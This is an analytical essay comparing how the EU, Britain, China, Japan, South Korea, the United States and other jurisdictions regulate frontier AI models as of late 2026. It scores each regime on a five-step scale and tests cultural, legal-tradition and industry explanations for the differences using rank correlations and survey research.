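Commentators often describe the AI Act as precautionary, and parts of it are. The presumption at 10²⁵ puts the burden of proof on the developer, and the code explicitly invokes the precautionary principle for risks that science can't yet fully assess. Signatories agree to consider where AI research is heading when they identify risks, so they can't wait for a danger to appear in a finished model.

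But a developer does not need permission to release a frontier model. It notifies the Commission, does its own assessment, submits its report and can then proceed unless officials intervene. In this respect the Act resembles REACH registration more than drug approval.

Much of the Act also does not depend on how capable a model is. It treats a simple program that ranks job applicants as high-risk because of its use, but not a far more powerful model that writes poems. Most makers of high-risk systems will check their own compliance. The Act comes closest to licensing with products such as certain medical devices, which need an outside body's approval before sale.

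| Part of the Act | What sets off the duty | Step | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation and copyright policy | Being a general-purpose model, usually above 10²³ operations | 3 | In force |
| Notice, testing and incident reports | 10²⁵ operations or designation | 3 | In force |
| Cybersecurity and reducing systemic risk | The same, with details that depend on capability tiers under the code | 4 | In force |
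| Orders to reduce a risk | Serious and substantiated concern after an evaluation | 2 | Available since August, not yet used |
| High-risk uses | Intended use | 4, with 5 for some products | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
| Prohibited practices | Type of use | A ban, so not on the scale | In force |

All of these duties are binding, although the capability tiers bind developers only indirectly, through the general duty to reduce systemic risk. Europe therefore has the step 4 rule that California's governor vetoed. The European version applies at a tenth of the compute, but it leaves developers more freedom to decide when a risk is unacceptable.

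European officials have so far used their authority less forcefully than American ones. The US Commerce Department got two Anthropic models withdrawn even though the US has no AI licensing law. The European Commission has an explicit power to withdraw models, but in its first four months of enforcement it only asked questions.

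## The United Kingdom, China, Japan, South Korea and other countries

The United States and the European Union differ in legal tradition, in how they make laws and in how many leading AI developers they have, so comparing only the two can't show which difference matters. Other countries combine these features differently. Britain shares the common-law tradition with the United States but has no frontier developer of its own, if London-based Google DeepMind counts as American. China has frontier developers and courts that rarely restrain officials. Japan and South Korea have similar legal systems and similar scores for uncertainty avoidance, but their AI laws are very different.

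### Britain's tests by agreement

At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading AI companies agreed to let governments test their models before release. Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute to do this. The institute looks for dangerous abilities such as hacking, tries to break models' safeguards, and measures how much a model adds to what its user could already do.

No law triggers these tests. Developers choose which models to submit and need not wait for the results. In 2024, Computer Weekly wrote that a parliamentary committee was concerned about reports that some companies had not given the institute the access they had promised.

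The Labour Party won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. The new government repeated the promise that July, but no bill followed. In July 2025, a parliamentary question raised the idea of giving the institute statutory powers. Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied for the government that existing regulators should handle most AI systems at the point of use.

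Britain still had no frontier AI law in November 2026, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee listed ten gaps, including the lack of any power to obtain a model, require incident reports or stop a release. If the institute thinks a model is unsafe and the developer disagrees, the developer is not obliged to act. Parliament's human rights committee had already called for a new AI law and an oversight body "with teeth", as Woollacott (2026) reports in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*.

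Ministers gave mixed signals that autumn. On 12 October, the AI minister promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) to "legislate wherever necessary". The same day, the Cabinet Office announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that the government might use its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as hospitals, to cover serious AI incidents and near misses.

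The government tabled an amendment a week later. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent more of them, with consultation and detailed regulations to follow. Smith (2026) criticises the amendment in an opinion article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describing it as a much broader power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models. Both descriptions can be true, because a broad power imposes few duties until ministers write regulations under it.

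According to Smith, the law could cover a developer as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. That trigger is based on how much the country depends on a model, which is useful for preventing power cuts. It would not cover a model that could help someone make a virus but no essential service used. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the bill on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

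On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to have frontier models independently tested before release. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, reports that he argued Britain might lose access to the best models. Officials also feared that the institute might lose its early access to American models if Britain created a regulator. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, thinks Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

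The evidence for Reynolds's fear is fairly weak. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. The rate in Britain, which has no frontier AI law, is therefore four percentage points lower than in the EU, which has the AI Act, and differences in other laws may account for some of that gap. But compulsory testing before release could cause longer delays than the EU's duties do, and Britain's smaller market gives companies less reason to accept such delays.

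British policy so far fits Vogel's 1986 account of officials who negotiate with firms case by case. But Reynolds's stated reason was the risk of losing access, which has little to do with a preference for informal regulation. That risk also complicates the industry explanation, which predicts stricter rules in countries that mostly use foreign models. Dependence on foreign developers can instead make a government reluctant to regulate them.

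### China's review before release

China reviews generative AI services before the public can use them, regardless of how capable the underlying model is. Under its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, a company must carry out a security assessment and file its service with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, if the service is offered to the public in mainland China and can influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this includes most chatbots.

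A 2024 technical standard specifies the evidence a company must produce. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy. At least 90% of a sample of 1,000 answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it ought to answer. The 5% limit prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses almost everything.

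These pass marks suit a regulator worried mainly about what people will read, but they would be too low for weapons advice. If a model answered 5% of dangerous questions at random, a user who tried 14 of them would have about an even chance of getting at least one answer.

Officials run their own checks on filings, and companies wait for acceptance before launching. In practice, this makes the requirement a binding step 5 rule on the five-step scale, although the word "filing" suggests step 3. The regulator had accepted 346 services by the end of March 2025. The rule does not cover models that a company uses only internally, so a developer could build a model with dangerous abilities and run it in its own laboratory without filing.

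China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee published in September 2025, comes closer to a capability trigger. It sorts AI risks into tiers by where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread, and recommends stronger controls for higher tiers. It also discusses loss of human control and help with weapons. But the framework is voluntary, and its tiers have no numerical boundaries, so two companies could put similar models in different tiers. China's binding rules of 2023 don't use a compute threshold, though a draft of a Chinese AI law did, according to Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*.

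### Japan's guidance

Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, has no trigger. It obliges companies to cooperate with government policy but sets no penalties. The act created a headquarters of ministers under the prime minister to write a national AI plan. If an AI system infringes people's rights, the government can investigate and advise the companies involved.

The evidence therefore comes mostly from officials' own inquiries, often after something has gone wrong. That timing matches step 2, but the act does not give officials the usual power to order a fix. Japanese laws on privacy, copyright and negligence still apply, mostly at step 1.

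Japanese companies may treat ministry advice as mandatory. An expert interviewed for *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) said that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The expert gave the example of guidance on screening telecommunications suppliers on security grounds, which named no supplier, though everyone knew which one the ministries meant.

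Japan's government purchasing adds some pressure. A 2026 guideline requires companies that sell generative AI to the state to complete check sheets, and requires checks before a system goes into use and after any major model update. A supplier that ignores the guideline may lose the contract.

One anonymous interview is weak evidence of how an economy behaves. Guidance also works best on firms that deal with the same ministry year after year. An American developer with a small office in Tokyo has less to lose by ignoring it, and most frontier models come from such developers.

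### South Korea's compute threshold

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. Developers of the most powerful systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a process for handling safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. These are binding duties at step 4, with reporting at step 3, and the developer supplies the evidence.

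South Korea's government sets the trigger by decree under the act. Schwab and colleagues report that a system must meet three conditions: it was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, it uses state-of-the-art technology, and its effects could be severe. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is therefore exempt there, although the EU presumes that it poses a systemic risk.

Requiring all three conditions reduces false alarms but misses a larger share of dangerous models. If each condition alone caught 80% of dangerous models, and their misses were independent, only about 51% would meet all three. Under the state-of-the-art condition, a model could also drop out of the category when competitors overtake it, even though it would be as dangerous as before.

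The act is also mild in other ways. Its maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and a developer that manages its risks badly would be fined only if it ignored an official order. The government also said it would impose no fines for at least a year. Schwab and colleagues found that the act names no catastrophic danger, such as biological weapons, and creates no channel for reporting serious incidents to the state. In July, officials were consulting on more detailed rules for developers above the threshold.

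| Instrument | Trigger | Evidence, and who supplies it | Binding | Step | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK testing agreements | None | The institute's tests of models that developers submit | No | 3 in content | In use since 2023 |
| UK cyber bill amendment | Essential services' reliance on a model, by Smith's account | Left to later regulations | Would be | Likely 3 or 4 | Tabled in October |
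| China's generative AI measures | Public service that can influence opinion | The company's security assessment, which officials check | Yes | 5 in practice | In force since 2023 |
| China's safety framework | Risk tier, without numbers | The company's own grading | No | 4 in content | Guidance since 2025 |
| Japan's AI Promotion Act | None | Officials' inquiries, with companies' help | Yes, but without penalties | 2, without power to order a fix | In force since 2025 |
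| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10²⁶ operations and two further conditions | The developer's risk assessment | Yes | 4, with reporting at 3 | In force, with a grace period for fines |

### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Schwab and colleagues looked beyond these countries to see whether South Korea was typical. They chose nineteen countries and the EU, which they considered influential in AI policy but without a frontier developer, by which they meant that no company headquartered there had trained a model above 10²⁶ operations. The sample includes Britain, Japan, India, Brazil, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States or China.

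Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched each jurisdiction's laws, guidance, strategies and bills for provisions aimed at general-purpose AI. They covered assessments of large-scale risks, model evaluations, prohibitions and reports of serious incidents. They coded each provision by its wording, its legal force and who had to comply. They also recorded when a full search of a subject found nothing, which most trackers of AI law do not do.

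One study found 382 provisions in 101 documents, of which only 85 (22%) were binding. The EU and Brazil accounted for 44 of the binding provisions, and half the jurisdictions had none. Only the EU and South Korea tied a duty to a property of the model itself. Elsewhere, duties depended on who was using the AI or what they were using it for.

Britain's institute, like most in the sample, cannot enforce anything based on its findings. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI models, and only the EU's AI Office has that power. Singapore and India publish voluntary testing methods. Canada is expanding its institute, and an expert there expected no general AI law because the government's priority was commercial use.

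The most demanding texts outside the EU are bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria, which would make developers assess and test their models. None had passed by the end of July. Two Chilean experts expected their country's bill to go no further in its present form, since companies, academics and civil society groups had all opposed the government's revised text. Schwab and colleagues suggest that countries with smaller AI industries may be more ambitious regulators. The industry explanation also predicts this, but an unpassed bill is weak evidence, because legislators risk little by proposing strict duties.

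### Why most bans concern conduct

The researchers sorted the sample's 127 prohibitions into three groups. Ninety ban a use, such as making sexual images of children. Another 24 ban a capability, such as a system's ability to copy itself without limit, and 13 ban a harmful result however it comes about. About half of the bans on uses are in binding law, compared with about a fifth of the bans on capabilities.

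Most of the bans concern manipulation, children's safety, or human rights and justice. In these fields, the law usually prohibited the underlying conduct before AI made it easier. Only one ban concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive hacking. No ban in the sample states a capability threshold at which it takes effect.

A ban on conduct is much easier to pass when it extends existing law. A parliament that already punishes people for making sexual images of children can extend the offence to AI-generated images with a short amendment. Judges know how to interpret the offence, police already investigate it, and hardly anyone will defend the conduct. A prosecutor has to prove only what one person did, so the state can act without resolving disagreements about future models.

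A ban on models that can help build a biological weapon has no such foundation. Legislators would have to define "help", choose a test and a pass mark, decide who runs the test, and give that body access to the model before release. Developers could challenge each choice, and experts might disagree about all of them. Many countries already prohibit biological weapons, but those laws target people who build them and give regulators no reason to examine a model.

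Bans on conduct are usually enforced only after someone has broken them, which is too late to prevent an epidemic. Even for ordinary offences, enforcement may be patchy, since 56% of the prohibitions don't specify who should detect a breach.

These counts leave out defence and national security law, which may contain some bans on dangerous capabilities. Schwab and colleagues chose the jurisdictions deliberately, so the proportions might differ in a random sample. They counted each section of a document as one provision, which gives more weight to countries that divide their rules into many sections. They relied partly on AI translation for Korean and three other languages, and outside experts checked the results. The gap between 90 and 24 is too large for some miscounting to erase, but the exclusions could matter more because they may affect one group much more than another.

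### Similar scores, different rules

Japan and South Korea are close together near the top of Hofstede's published scores for uncertainty avoidance, and Britain and China are close together near the bottom.

| Country | Uncertainty avoidance | Main approach to advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 92 | Guidance without penalties |
| South Korea | 85 | Binding duties above a compute threshold |
| Britain | 35 | Testing by agreement |
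| China | 30 | Official review before public release |

Each pair contains one country with binding rules that apply early and one without them. The score therefore can't explain the difference within either pair. If unease about ambiguity drives such rules, China's low score should also have made early review less likely. The Chinese state controlled publishing long before chatbots existed, and its AI rules extend that control to them. Britain's choice is easier to explain by its dependence on American developers.

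Japan and South Korea both have legal systems with strong Continental roots, so Morag-Levine's theory suggests that officials in both countries would have authority to act on suspicion. South Korea gave its officials some of this authority. Japan's AI act did not, although Japan had required officials to examine new chemicals before manufacture since 1973.

The industry explanation does not account well for the difference between South Korea and Japan either. By the mapping's definition, no Korean company had trained a model above 10²⁶ operations, so the Korean threshold placed no burden on domestic developers. A Japanese law with the same threshold would also have placed no burden on domestic developers, because no Japanese company had reached it.

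Copying foreign rules partly explains the form of the Korean act. In the mapping, only South Korea and the EU combine a capability trigger with a power to designate further models, and the Korean compute threshold is the same as the one in Biden's 2023 order. Public alarm about sexual deepfakes in 2024 may explain why the act also requires labels on AI-generated content, but it doesn't explain the compute threshold. Copying also doesn't explain why Japan, which had the same foreign examples, didn't follow them.

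Administrative culture may explain Japan's choice better than any survey score. If companies treat guidance as an order, a government has less need for fines. The Japanese and South Korean acts may then differ less in practice than in their wording, particularly since the maximum fine for a developer that ignores an official order in South Korea is about $20,000. But South Korean ministries also have a long history of steering companies informally, and their government still chose a binding threshold.

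## Testing the cultural explanation against its rivals

Administrative culture has no single measure, but two of its supposed components, uncertainty avoidance and legal tradition, vary enough between countries to compare with their AI rules. The comparison also includes Canada and Singapore because Schwab and colleagues searched both and found no binding duty on developers to evaluate their models.

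| Jurisdiction | Step in law | Step in practice | Uncertainty avoidance | Legal tradition | Leading developers | Last major change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 1 | 1 | 8 | Common law | No | No binding rule |
| China | 5 | 5 | 30 | Civil law, one-party state | Yes | August 2023 |
| Britain | 1 | 3 | 35 | Common law | No | November 2023 |
| United States | 3 | 5 | 46 | Common law | Yes | September 2026, with deadlines added in December |
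| Canada | 1 | 1 | 48 | Mostly common law | No | No binding rule |
| South Korea | 4 | 4 | 85 | Civil law | No | January 2026 |
| Japan | 2 | 2 | 92 | Civil law | No | September 2025 |
| European Union | 4 | 4 | 23 to 112 | Mostly civil law | No | August 2026 |

"Step in law" is the highest step at which a binding duty on developers of advanced models was in force in early December 2026. A country without such a duty is at step 1, since ordinary liability still applies. "Step in practice" is the strictest treatment developers met during 2026. The scores are Hofstede's, as listed in the online textbook chapter *Motivation and emotion/Book/2022/Uncertainty avoidance* (2022). The *Dimension data matrix* on his website dates from December 2015.

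Several placements are debatable. China's measures refer only to "filing", but companies need official acceptance before launch, so China is at step 5 in both columns. The James Madison Institute, a free-market advocacy group, also describes the Chinese government as having a veto over AI products. American officials held models back too, which the Center for American Progress and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) both call licensing. But no American law requires approval, so the United States is at step 3 in law and step 5 in practice.

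Japan is at step 2 although its officials can't order a fix. South Korea and the EU stay at step 4 although neither has yet punished anyone. A second analyst might rate any of these one step higher or lower. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) has the same problem, because a single analyst rated its six AI governance arrangements. It concludes that so few cases can reveal patterns but not causes.

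### The rank correlation

Spearman's rank correlation is suitable here because the steps show only order. It compares each country's rank on one measure with its rank on the other, and runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. Leaving out the EU, which has no single score, there are seven countries. Singapore, Britain and Canada tie at step 1, so each gets a rank of 2, the average of the three lowest ranks.

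| Country | Rank by score | Rank by step | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| China | 2 | 7 | −5 | 25 |
| Britain | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| United States | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| Canada | 5 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| South Korea | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Japan | 7 | 4 | 3 | 9 |

The squared differences add up to 46. The usual formula gives 1 − (6 × 46)/(7 × 48), or 0.18, but it assumes no ties. To correct for them, take the spread of seven untied ranks, (7³ − 7)/12 = 28, and subtract (3³ − 3)/12 = 2 for the three-way tie in the steps, leaving 26. The corrected correlation is

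(28 + 26 − 46) / (2 × √(28 × 26)) = 0.15

With seven cases, a correlation has to reach about 0.79 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A correlation of 0.15 is far below that. But with so few cases, the data are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.8. The result therefore neither supports nor rules out the idea that uncertainty avoidance drives AI rules.

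| Version | Correlation | Needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| All seven by law | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| United States by practice, others by law | 0.11 | 0.79 |
| All seven by practice | −0.04 | 0.79 |
| China at step 3 | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| Japan at step 1 | −0.08 | 0.79 |
| Without Canada and Singapore | −0.30 | 1.00 |
| EU added, with Denmark's score (23) | −0.01 | 0.74 |
| EU added, with Germany's score (65) | 0.21 | 0.74 |
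| EU added, with Greece's score (112) | 0.27 | 0.74 |

Moving the United States from step 3 to step 5 on the five-step scale barely changes the correlation, because its score is the median of the seven. A country in the middle of one ranking has little influence on the correlation wherever it stands in the other. China has far more influence because it combines a low score with the highest step.

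Countries with higher uncertainty avoidance might instead prefer numerical triggers to officials' judgment. Of the seven countries, only the United States and South Korea have binding compute thresholds, and they rank fourth and sixth counting up from the lowest score. Japan, which scores highest, has no trigger at all. Of the 21 possible pairs of countries, 6 (29%) have a combined rank at least as high as that of the United States and South Korea.

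### Legal tradition does better

Morag-Levine's theory about legal tradition fits the same table better. The four civil-law jurisdictions are at steps 2, 4, 4 and 5 in law, and the four common-law countries are at 1, 1, 1 and 3. Of the 70 ways to divide the eight jurisdictions into two groups of four, only 4 (about 6%) produce a gap at least this wide in either direction. Without China, whose one-party state may matter more than its legal codes, the figure is 9%.

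These figures just miss the 5% standard, which is respectable for so few cases, but they depend heavily on the United States. If the United States is scored on its practice instead of its law, a random division does as well 31% of the time. A fair test of this theory excludes actions taken under defence powers, which keeps the United States at step 3. But the theory then does not account for the most severe restriction that any of these common-law governments placed on a frontier model. The theory is also wrong about Britain, which it placed between the United States and the Continent but which is below both.

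Bargaining power separates the jurisdictions about as well. The three largest markets, the United States, China and the EU, are at steps 3, 5 and 4, and South Korea is the only one of the other five above step 2. Three jurisdictions chosen at random would stand out this much about 7% of the time, or 5% if the United States is placed by its practice instead of its law. Companies will meet a government's demands to stay in a large market, whereas British ministers fear losing access to the best models. The 7% overstates the support for this explanation, which came from looking at the outcomes, whereas the prediction about legal tradition was made beforehand. A fair test of bargaining power would use rules not yet written, and the demanding bills in Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would count against it if they passed.

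The industry explanation correctly predicts the law in only three of the eight jurisdictions, the United States, South Korea and the EU. It predicted that countries with leading developers would stay at steps 1 to 3 and that countries using foreign models would go higher.

### Rules that changed while the culture did not

Comparing a country with itself over a few years holds its culture nearly constant. Between January 2025 and June 2026, Hofstede's uncertainty avoidance score for the United States stayed at 46 and the common law did not change. If the rules change anyway, something else must account for the timing. Five episodes are clear enough to score.

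| Episode | Explanations that fit | Explanations that don't |
|---|---|---|
| EU adds binding duties for general-purpose models, 2022–2023 | Alarming events, industry interests | National security |
| Trump revokes Biden's reporting duty, January 2025 | Party politics | None clearly |
| Governors weaken the California and New York bills, 2024–2025 | Industry interests, copying in New York | Party politics |
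| Britain does not pass its promised law, 2024–2026 | None | Party politics, industry interests |
| American officials hold back new models, June 2026 | Alarming events, national security | Party politics, industry interests |

The rival explanations all have modest records. Alarming events and industry interests each fit two of the five episodes, and the other three fit one each. Even counting the EU as a fit for industry interests is generous. The EU mostly uses foreign models, so that explanation predicts strict regulation, but this was already true in 2021, when the first draft of the AI Act left such models alone. ChatGPT's arrival explains why the EU began regulating them when it did.

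Britain is the most instructive case in which the rival explanations fail. The party that won the 2024 election had promised a law, the country has no frontier developer to protect, and its government saw the same alarming models as everyone else. Each of these facts gave reason to expect a statute, but Britain did not pass one. Dependence on American companies explains this outcome best, but it was not on the original list of rival explanations.

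The next test may come soon. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Congress had three serious frontier AI bills before it in early December, each of which would let the government block dangerous models.

- **MONITOR Act:** developers would need approval before release, which would in effect write the administration's current practice into law.
- **SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft):** government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and officials could limit how fast a developer's models improve. Most of its measures would wait 18 months.
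- **FRONTIER Act, as revised:** this is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.

None of the bills would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues also expected Democrats to take control of Congress in January. If new duties pass only after that, party politics will look like a stronger explanation. If Republicans vote for them in large numbers, alarm will be the better explanation. A licensing statute would put the United States at step 5 in law and raise the figure for legal tradition from 6% to 31%.

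### Similar countries, different rules

Comparing culturally similar countries is another way to hold culture constant. Britain and Ireland are the closest pair available. They share the common law, a language and an uncertainty avoidance score of 35. Yet developers of frontier models have binding step 4 duties in Ireland and none in Britain, because Ireland is in the EU and Britain left it. Britain did not leave over AI, so this is close to a natural experiment. However, it shows the effect of a shared legislature, not what Irish officials would have chosen alone.

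The EU also allows the reverse comparison, because Denmark scores 23 and Poland 93 but both are subject to the same Act. Negotiating a shared law may have hidden real differences in what the two governments wanted. But the three governments that resisted binding duties for models in 2023 were those of France, Italy and Germany, which score 86, 75 and 65. If unease about ambiguity made governments want early duties, these three would have been unlikely to lead the opposition.

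Canada and the United States score 48 and 46 and share most of their legal inheritance, but only the United States has binding disclosure duties. The industry explanation predicted the opposite, since Canada uses mostly American models. Canada's own developer, Cohere, has trained nothing above 10²⁶ operations, according to the estimates that Schwab and colleagues used. A simpler reason may be that Canada gains little by ordering California companies to disclose what California already makes them publish.

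Japan and South Korea remain the hardest pair to explain. Legal tradition, uncertainty avoidance and industry interests all predicted similar rules in the two countries, but the rules differ, and none of the explanations tested here accounts for the difference.

### What surveys of the public found

Published research has mostly examined what citizens want rather than what agencies do. The study closest to the present question, *Government regulation or industry self-regulation of AI* (Wilczek, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Eder, 2024), combined Hofstede's scores for ten European countries with 7,855 people's answers to a Eurobarometer survey from November 2019. About 58% of respondents thought ethical AI needed "public policy intervention", and 18% thought industry could deal with the issues itself.

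People in countries that scored higher on uncertainty avoidance were more likely to worry that nobody would be accountable when AI went wrong, and those who worried about this were more likely to want government regulation. Wilczek and colleagues conclude that culture shapes regulatory preferences through such concerns. But the overall relationship between uncertainty avoidance and wanting government regulation was practically zero, with a coefficient of −0.001. The relationship with wanting industry self-regulation was positive, at 0.016 per point of the score. Taken at face value, this means the odds that a citizen prefers self-regulation would be about 2.2 times as high in a country scoring 50 points higher, which is the reverse of what the simple cultural theory implies.

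That second result is weaker than it looks. The regressions also control for each country's media system, which sorts the ten countries into five pairs, such as Italy with France and the Czech Republic with Poland. The estimated effect of uncertainty avoidance therefore depends on differences within those pairs, and Britain and Ireland have the same score. The regressions also treat thousands of respondents as separate evidence about culture, although there are only ten national scores. The study is good evidence against a strong link between uncertainty avoidance and support for government regulation, but weak evidence for a link to self-regulation.

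*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a larger experiment with a similar result. In December 2025, 14,239 people in seven countries chose between pairs of invented policies. The policies differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Putting safety first made people 12 percentage points more likely to choose a policy, about four times the effect of either other feature.

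This preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and weakest in India and China, though in China it was not statistically significant. Ranking the countries by these groups gives a correlation with uncertainty avoidance of only about 0.3. Individual beliefs were better predictors. People who thought AI was risky or unpredictable cared most about safety. Neither political ideology nor trust in government predicted support for regulation.

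If public opinion determined the rules, Britain and the United States would have had strict ones by then. Lundgren and Tallberg judged American policy the least consistent with public preferences and EU policy the most. Their description of the American approach as market-led fits the policy at the time of the survey, but not the interventions of the following summer. They also found that highly educated, high-income professionals put less weight on safety than other people did. Officials mostly belong to that group, which may be one reason the rules reflect public unease so unevenly.

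Other surveys also fail to show that continental Europeans are more anxious about AI than people in English-speaking countries. In Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets*, 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI already harmed society, compared with 35% in continental Europe. The University of Exeter's *Consistent social divides across Europe about perceptions of AI and job security* reports that opinions on generative AI split along similar lines in eight European countries, including Britain and Poland, which are 58 points apart on Hofstede's scale.

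Some researchers prefer an institutional explanation to a cultural one. *WEIRD institutions and consumers' perceptions of artificial intelligence in 31 countries* found fewer positive views of AI where democratic institutions were more developed. Filipovic and co-authors found that university students in Britain preferred decentralised rules while those in Poland wanted a balance, and attributed the difference to the two countries' welfare systems. Uncertainty avoidance could explain the difference equally well, and a comparison of only two countries can't separate the two explanations.

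The remaining rival explanation is state capacity. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) treats technical and economic resources as limits on what a state can build, inspect or regulate, but holds that none of them determines how good its regulation is. The British case supports this view, since Britain can inspect frontier models but has not claimed the power to restrict them.

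### Does culture shape the form of a rule?

A narrower claim is that culture influences whether a government acts through a statute, a code or informal pressure more than it influences strictness. Much of the record fits this claim. Britain negotiates access with companies, which is consistent with Vogel's 1986 account. Japanese ministries issue guidance, and companies reportedly treat it as an order. American states wrote numerical thresholds and fines into statutes, and China extended its existing control of publishing to chatbots.

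Schwab and colleagues found that four in five of the bodies responsible for general-purpose AI had mandates older than the technology, and that most incident reports go through channels built for other purposes. A government that already has a regulator and a set of forms will tend to use them. This is a strong reason to expect AI rules to keep the form of earlier rules, but habit and convenience could explain that without a national attitude to uncertainty.

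Schwab and colleagues also conclude that jurisdictions "converge on form, but diverge on force", which differs from the narrower claim mostly in wording. They use "form" to mean the subjects that a country's provisions cover, such as incident reporting, and "force" to mean whether the provisions bind anyone. In the narrower claim, form also includes whether a provision binds. Their finding that only 22% of provisions are binding therefore leaves plenty of variation that culture could explain, though it doesn't show that culture is the cause.

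The American record is the main evidence against the cultural explanation. Kagan's theory predicted detailed written duties that opponents could fight over in court. Federal officials instead used a secret letter, a private request to delay a launch and an unpublished framework. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the result a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. The theories predicted this kind of informal pressure in Britain or Japan. South Korea is a smaller exception in the other direction, because it passed a statute even though its ministries tend to work informally.

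Showing that form is steadier than strictness requires a country where at least one of them changed. Neither has changed much in Japan or the EU since their AI laws took effect, but both changed in the United States. Within three years, the federal government used a compulsory reporting order, a voluntary testing order, export controls and a one-page accord, so form was no steadier than strictness. State laws kept their form during this period, which suggests that the claim holds better for legislatures than for presidents. If Congress now turns the informal reviews into a detailed statute with access to the courts, the American pattern that Kagan described will have returned after a short interruption. If the reviews go on for years without such a statute, the claim will have failed in the country where it had the most evidence.
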